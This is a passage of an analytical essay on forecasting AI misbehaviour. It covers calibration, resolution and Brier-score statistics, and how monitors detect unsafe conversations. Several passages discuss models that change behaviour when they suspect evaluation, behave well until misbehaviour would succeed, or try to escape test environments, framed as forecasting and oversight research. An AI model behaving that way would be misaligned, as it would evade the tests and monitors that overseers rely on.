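Detection can fail more completely when the kind of misbehaviour is new. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure excluded from its training data, including one in which the model suspects an evaluation and changes its behaviour. With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of only 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds and almost none of some of them.

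These figures don't separate calibration from resolution. The classifier may have ranked the new failures above harmless conversations of the same sort but scored them too low to set off the alarm, or it may not have distinguished them at all. Recalibration could help in the first case if somebody had examples of the new failures, but not in the second.

Another approach is to extend assessors from what a model can do to what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds such measurements to the 18 demand ratings. The tendency to answer too readily made a difference on benchmarks where the accompanying text doesn't contain the answer to half of the questions. This is still a forecast of right and wrong answers, and it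 doesn't show that a measured tendency would predict serious misbehaviour in a new setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to a questionnaire, one way of measuring tendencies, don't show how safely it would behave in real use.

### Training a model to fail more predictably

A milder version of the problem arises when evaluators know what kind of failure to expect but it is too rare to appear in their tests. A method by Erik Jones and others estimates such failures by extrapolation. Evaluators give every test prompt a risk score and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above each level τ:

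log(share above τ) ≈ aτ + b

In a deployment with n prompts, roughly one prompt should exceed the level at which the share of prompts scoring above it is 1/n. Solving for that level gives a forecast of the worst score, −(log n + b)/a.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction, but it can be far too low if the tests miss a rare and dangerous kind of case. In one experiment, a program has to cross a grid, and 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. A test sample of 100 grids has about an 86% chance of containing none of these, but 2,000 grids in deployment contain three on average.

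Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecast. They train the model further to reduce the squared gap between the extrapolated scores and the scores that occur in a larger sample, and call this squared gap the forecastability loss. At first, models often became predictable by becoming riskier on many tasks, so the researchers blocked any part of a training update that would raise the risk on a task.

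They compared this with recalibration, which adjusts the forecast with two fitted numbers and leaves the model unchanged, and with ordinary fine-tuning to reduce the failures themselves. In their language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the rare cases were prompts optimised to extract it. The figures below are the factors by which the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell.

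| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration only | under 20 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning to reduce failures | under 20 | 15 |
| The same, then recalibration | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, then recalibration | about 75 | 52 |

Recalibration was therefore more useful for a model whose failures already followed a regular pattern. In the password game, forecastability training also made the model about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, while changing its other behaviour much less.

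Schwarzer and Niekum's method doesn't solve the problem of untested conditions, because its training samples contained the rare failures. They tested it on new passwords and new grids, but not on a new kind of failure. They also point out that their models were small and that the rare cases were artificial. A developer could use the method for a failure that it can already produce in the laboratory, but would have no training samples for a failure that nobody has seen.

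### When no outcomes are available

In all these studies, researchers could tell what had carried over because they had the outcomes. Without outcomes, a forecaster can't even tell which kind of change has occurred.

B's flags show why. In the tests, B flagged 75% of the scenarios with misbehaviour and 12.5% of the others. As long as those two percentages hold,

share of scenarios flagged = 0.125 + 0.625 × base rate

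If B flags 70 of 160 new scenarios, or 43.75%, the formula gives a base rate of 50% without using any outcomes. At that base rate, B should raise the forecasts to 86% for flagged scenarios and 22% for the rest. But B would also flag 70 scenarios if the new conditions contained a larger share of dangerous scenarios and the model behaved in each kind as before. The model would then misbehave in 42 of the 70 flagged scenarios and 6 of the other 90, for a base rate of 30%, and the original forecasts would be exactly right. The flags would also look the same if the model had learned to behave well in scenarios that resemble tests. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing why the model misbehaves, which analyzing the forecasts can't reveal.

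The case for putting resolution first is weaker when the first failure may be irreversible, because it relies on somebody correcting the probabilities later, when the harm may already be done. A ranking can still help a developer decide which of several new uses to try first, but whether to try any of them depends on how likely a disaster is. A record of good calibration isn't enough either, because under van Amsterdam's theorem it carries over only to kinds of situation that the record already covers, and only if the model behaves in them as it did before.

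A developer can try to avoid the problem by extending a model's powers in small steps and recalibrating the forecasts after each one, so that each new forecast draws on outcomes from similar conditions. This should work if behaviour changes gradually. It fails if the model behaves well until misbehaviour would succeed, because none of the earlier steps would show any misbehaviour.

The shifts in the experiments are much smaller than this. Moving from exam questions to reasoning problems gives a model no reason to behave differently. The researchers also had an answer key, and mistakes had no consequences. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer in one respect, because the model rarely identifies the replayed conversations as tests, but it covers only the kinds of conversation that users already have.

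A forecaster may pass many tests under apparently new conditions without having faced a real change. Van Amsterdam argues that if calibration and discrimination both stay the same in a new setting, the setting probably isn't meaningfully different from the old one. A result is more reassuring if one of them changes as the theory predicts while the other holds. By that standard, the most informative result here comes from the assessor based on demand ratings, which stayed nearly calibrated for o1 on new benchmarks while its ranking got worse.

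## How small samples blur calibration and resolution

The assessor's low calibration error on new benchmarks is informative because the researchers checked it against thousands of answers. People who forecast what next year's AI systems will do usually have between ten and forty outcomes. With so few, a calibrated forecaster will probably look miscalibrated, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the cases will seem able to sort likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Even so, ten forecasts can be fair evidence that someone sorts well, though they are almost no evidence of calibration.

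### What chance adds to each term

Suppose a forecaster says 50% for four independent events, and each really has a 50% chance. Exactly two of the four will happen only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise the observed frequency is 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, and the gap from 50% raises the miscalibration term even though the forecasts matched the true chances.

The size of this effect follows from the variance of a frequency. Let qₖ be the true frequency of the event among cases given the kth probability, meaning the frequency that would emerge if the forecaster used that probability for ever. The observed frequency oₖ comes from nₖ outcomes. If these are independent, oₖ has a mean of qₖ and a variance of qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is then, on average,

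(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ

The left part is real miscalibration and the right part is chance. The miscalibration term weights each group by nₖ/N, which cancels the nₖ, so chance adds an average of

Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ) / N

The same scatter in the observed frequencies also inflates measured resolution. It raises the average of oₖ² by the amount above, but it also raises the average of o², the squared base rate, which the resolution formula subtracts. If the forecaster uses each of the K values equally often, the second increase is 1/K of the first. Measured resolution is then too high by (1 − 1/K) times the bias in miscalibration, and the uncertainty term is too low by the remaining 1/K of that bias. The three errors cancel, so the Brier score has no bias.

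Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts, four each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The values of q(1 − q) are 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, which sum to 0.85. Dividing by 20 gives 0.0425.

| | True value | Average measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0425 |
| Resolution | 0.08 | 0.114 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.2415 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In a very large sample, a miscalibration of 0.0425 would mean that the forecasts were typically off by 21 percentage points. This forecaster could not get a measured value of zero even with the luckiest outcomes, because no whole number of events is 30% of four. It would take 170 forecasts to bring the average measured miscalibration down to 0.005.

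Now suppose someone assigns the same five values at random to 20 coin flips, four flips to each value. The true resolution is zero, but the measured resolution averages 0.05, nearly as much as forecaster B's 0.053. In *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) simulated an agent that guesses at random on about 350 prediction-market questions. With ten bins, its measured resolution was 0.0091. The formula gives an average of 0.0064 for forecasts with no information, so chance can easily account for all of the 0.0091.

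The bias is harmless when each value has enough cases. OpenAI had about 700,000 replies in each category, so chance added only about 10 to miscalibration terms of more than 1,300.

The ECE has the same problem. For the 20 forecasts above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average ECE of 0.16, which is worse than GPT-5.5's on either benchmark in the Princeton tests. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding bias". An estimated error can be positive or negative, and taking its absolute value folds the negative values onto the positive ones. In their illustration, a true error of 1 percentage point produces an average measured error of 2.5 points, while a true error of 4.5 points produces an average measured error of 4.7 points. The bias is therefore largest for the best-calibrated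 forecasters.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues, who study medical predictions, warn that a model can seem less fair to a group of patients just because the group is small. The same effect should appear when forecasts are required to be calibrated within subgroups of tasks. If a forecaster is equally well calibrated on coding tasks and on a rare kind of security task, the security forecasts will look worse calibrated because there are fewer of them.

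### How bins move error between the terms

Using fewer bins can reduce the bias because each bin then holds more forecasts, but it also changes what the terms measure. The table gives the average results for the same calibrated forecaster under four groupings. The three-bin version puts 10% with 30% and 70% with 90%. In the last row, the forecaster varies each number very slightly, so that no two are the same.

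| Bins | Measured miscalibration | Measured resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0085 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0275 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.0425 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.2415 |

The same forecaster seems unable to sort anything with one bin, but with 20 bins appears to sort perfectly and to be badly miscalibrated.

The three-bin terms also combine to 0.178, while the Brier score is 0.17. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that one must also add the variance of the forecasts within each bin and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes. Here the variance averages 0.008 and twice the covariance averages 0.016, which brings the total to 0.17. The covariance reflects the forecaster's knowledge that the 30% events were more likely than the 10% events, which the bins hide.

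Stephenson and colleagues recommend counting both extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to the number of bins. They tried this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score.

Fewer bins can also hide real miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for how many bins a test can use and still be reliable. It applies to forecasts of quantities, where outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast. The worked example has 5,000 outcomes and a forecast error that alternates in direction 50 times across the scale. If the chances of a false alarm and of a missed error can total no more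 than 10%, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of outcomes, so 1,000 outcomes would allow only about 12 bins, far too few to reveal an error that changes direction so often.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports a compatible result for squared calibration error. The binned estimate is always biased, and the bias becomes negligible only when there are far fewer bins than forecasts.

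### What the corrections can repair

Subtracting an estimate of the bias brings the terms closer to the truth on average, but makes them vary more from one sample to the next. For a group of nₖ forecasts, the estimate is oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1), which equals the contribution of chance on average but can be far off in any one case. If a forecaster says 30% four times and the event happens once, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0625, so the corrected squared gap is −0.06, even though a squared error cannot be negative. If the event never happens, the correction is zero. If the forecaster used the value only once, the correction cannot be calculated.

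Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, prove that no decomposition can be free of bias, and offer one with smaller biases than the standard version. They find that measured resolution can be too low as well as too high. It can be too low if the number of times the forecaster uses each value also varies by chance. The example above fixed that number at four.

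*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition* (2011) points out that the measured terms exaggerate how much recalibration would help. Going by those terms, recalibration in the example would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.1275 on average. But the forecaster is already calibrated, and replacing each forecast probability with its observed frequency would raise the average score on new questions to 0.2125, because frequencies from four cases are so unreliable. The argument that anyone with a record of outcomes can repair calibration therefore holds only if the record is long.

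For absolute errors, Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimate the true error that would produce the measured one on average. They set the estimate to zero if chance alone would produce an error at least as large. The version that removed the most bias in their simulations shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, but it could make the estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

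Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted observed frequency against forecast for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and the plots looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic recalibration to set the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours when the lower forecast has the higher observed frequency, repeating this until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. The remaining groups are the bins, and their frequencies are the recalibrated forecasts. The decomposition then adds up exactly, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative.

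At Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. Their CORP terms were 0.066 for miscalibration and 0.044 for resolution. A statistical model scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017 and a resolution of 0.056. With 86 forecasts, though, chance also contributes a good deal to these terms.

CORP assumes that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies. If B's labels were swapped, CORP would merge the two groups and report zero resolution, whereas Murphy's formula gives 0.053. The assumption also removes some spurious resolution. For the person who assigned five values at random to 20 coin flips, the average falls from 0.05 to 0.016. It can't fall to zero, because higher forecasts sometimes go with higher frequencies by chance.

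The method gives clear answers when there is enough data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasts of record heat, cold and wind for all land outside Antarctica, from 708 starting times in 2022. AI models predicted too few records, and a conventional physics-based model produced more false alarms. The models' scores differed mainly because of miscalibration, not because some were better at telling extreme conditions from ordinary ones.

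Consistency bars show how far chance could have moved the estimates, without changing them. An analyst assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, simulates the outcomes many times, and marks the range that contains, for example, 90% of the simulated frequencies. For 20 forecasts of 70%, the range is 11 to 17 events, or 55% to 85%. Because this range is 30 percentage points wide, an observed frequency inside it is only weak evidence of calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bars by default because the bars show whether chance alone could explain the departures from calibration. Metaculus's resampling test applied the same reasoning to a whole Brier score. Confidence bars, by contrast, are drawn around the observed frequency and show which true frequencies are plausible.

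### What ten forecasts can test

Suppose someone makes ten forecasts about next year's models, five at 80% and five at 20%. A good result would be that at least four of the likely events happen and at most one of the unlikely ones does. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance of at least four out of five is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.74

By symmetry, the chance of at most one unlikely event happening is also 0.74, so the chance of both results is 0.54. If every event is a coin flip, the chance is 6/32 for each half and 0.035 for both. The good result is therefore about 15 times as likely from the calibrated forecaster as from one who can't sort the events at all.

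The same result hardly tests calibration, as the chances for other forecasters show.

| True frequency behind 80% | True frequency behind 20% | Chance of the good result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.54 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.035 |

An underconfident forecaster is the most likely to get the good result, and an overconfident one gets it more than a quarter of the time.

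We need about 60 forecasts of 80% to estimate the frequency of the predicted events to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, because 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) must be no more than 0.1. A forecaster who uses 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% needs about 330 forecasts in total to estimate all five frequencies that precisely.

Rare events need far more forecasts. A margin of ten percentage points is useless around a forecast of 1%, and narrowing it to half a point takes about 1,500 forecasts. With 100 forecasts of 1%, the chance that none of the events happens is 37% if the forecasts are right and 13% if the true frequency is 2%. Developers can get enough data on misbehaviour rates by collecting thousands of conversations. But a question such as whether a new model will try to escape its test environment at any point before release has only one outcome per model, so nobody will have 1,500 outcomes.

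Resolution is easier to test here only because the gap between 80% and 20% is large. If the true frequencies were 55% and 45%, an evaluator would need about 300 forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Luck and skill

Comparing total scores takes many forecasts too. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares two hypothetical forecasters, one who is always 10 percentage points off and one who knows the true probability of every event. The errors add only 0.01 to the average Brier score. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

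In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by d, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation due to luck of at most d/√N. For forecasts that differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, that is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York in 2010 by 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributes the win to luck.

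Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same variance to calculate the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage in an AI agent that competes with a prediction market. They assume that each event has about a 50% chance of happening and that the agent's forecasts differ from the market price by 15 points.

| True advantage in Brier score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
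| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

In their simulation, three agents with real information beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 forecasts. None of these advantages was statistically significant, as expected from the table.

These calculations assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If they don't, differences in difficulty can outweigh differences in skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in seven language models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure well, but it is far smaller than the first.

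### Three records of AI forecasts

In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored ten predictions, much like those in the example, that its author had made in January. In each of five areas, the author had given an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. For instance, AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, but probably not a wedding for 100 guests.

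By 13 August, AI had achieved two of the five easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably achieved a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether it had achieved the birthday party task, and a coherent four-minute video seemed likely by December. AI had not achieved four of the five harder tasks. The author judged the fifth, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal, "beaten in spirit".

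If one or both of the open tasks succeed and no more of the harder ones do, we will have the good result from the example. But coin flips are the wrong comparison, because anyone can see that a wedding is harder to organise than a birthday party. Suppose any AI that can do the harder task in a pair can also do the easier one. Somebody with no idea how far AI would get might then consider three outcomes equally likely in each pair: AI does neither task, only the easier one, or both. The chance of the good result would then be 0.13, compared with 0.51 if the 80% and 20% were right, so the result would favour the author's forecasts by a factor of only 4, not 15.

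The author mostly contributed by deciding how difficult to make each pair. That is a matter of calibration, and five outcomes at each probability are too few to test it. A single doubtful verdict moves the observed frequency by 20 percentage points, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about the birthday party.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had more questions and many more forecasters, with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

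That doesn't show that the groups are equally skilled. By MacKay's rule, if two forecasters differ by 10 points on 38 yes-or-no questions, luck could easily produce a gap of 0.03 between their Brier scores, three times the amount that always being 10 points off adds to a score. Larger differences did show up. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the participants. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

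On AI, the groups seem further apart. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the progress that occurred on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The experts gave 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and 2 in 1,000 under the experts', which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But faster progress in AI could have caused all four. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as the probabilities allow, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of each group's probabilities, and the factor would be less than 4.

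The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. It concludes that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence of whose long-run forecasts to believe. I would put even less weight on the lack of correlation, because luck in the accuracy scores makes any real correlation look weaker than it is.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. It judged the median forecasts for five benchmarks to be mostly right.

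| Benchmark | Earlier score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The earlier scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open, where Epoch AI reports them. On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the actual score than a forecast of no change, although only slightly so on SWE-Bench Verified. This is decent evidence that the forecasters knew roughly how fast scores would rise.

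Four of the five outcomes exceeded the median forecast, which is little evidence about calibration. Outcomes should exceed calibrated medians half the time, but chance alone would put at least four of five on the same side 37.5% of the time. The survey also asked about the combined revenue of three AI companies, which was $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion, and about public concern over technology, which was lower than forecast. With these included, five of the seven outcomes were above the median, which is no more surprising.

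Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. One became void when OpenAI dropped the category. The median forecasts for the other three were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The Brier score is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Because all three events happened, the uncertainty and resolution terms would be zero for any forecasts, so the decomposition attributes the entire score to miscalibration. Yet if those probabilities were correct and the events independent, all three would happen 12% of the time.

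Having 421 forecasters makes the median forecast more stable but doesn't add outcomes, so calibration can be tested on only about ten questions.

### When outcomes move together

Every figure so far, apart from the smallest-probability calculation for the tournament, treats outcomes as independent. The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by a "design effect". With m cases in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same cluster,

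design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests whose prompts come from a small number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if the correlation is perfect, a whole cluster counts as one observation.

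Correlation between outcomes also increases the bias in the measured terms. If the four outcomes at each value in the 20-forecast example had a correlation of 0.2, the calibrated forecaster's average measured miscalibration would rise from 0.0425 to 0.068.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the other 95. If a favourite wins, the observed frequencies are 20% for the favourites and 0% for the rest, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated, but still has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. All 100 forecasts depend on the same conclave, which isn't enough to show whether the favourites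 deserved 10% each.

When many questions share a cause, forecasters can also get ahead by gambling. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on one election that could go either way. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks one result and says 90% for everything that would follow from it scores 0.01 if that result occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.41. If there are many forecasters, some gambler will probably pick the right result and beat every honest forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends scoring forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts from different dates, so that no single event determines all the results.

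In forecasts of AI behaviour, the shared cause may be a change in how a developer trained the model. A change that raises many misbehaviour rates at once distorts a test of calibration more than a test of sorting.

When outcomes for the same model are correlated, asking more questions about that model helps little. At a correlation of 0.2, for example, 200 forecasts about one model are worth about 5 independent ones. Twenty forecasts about each of ten models are worth about 42, or fewer if the models come from the same developer and share most of their training.
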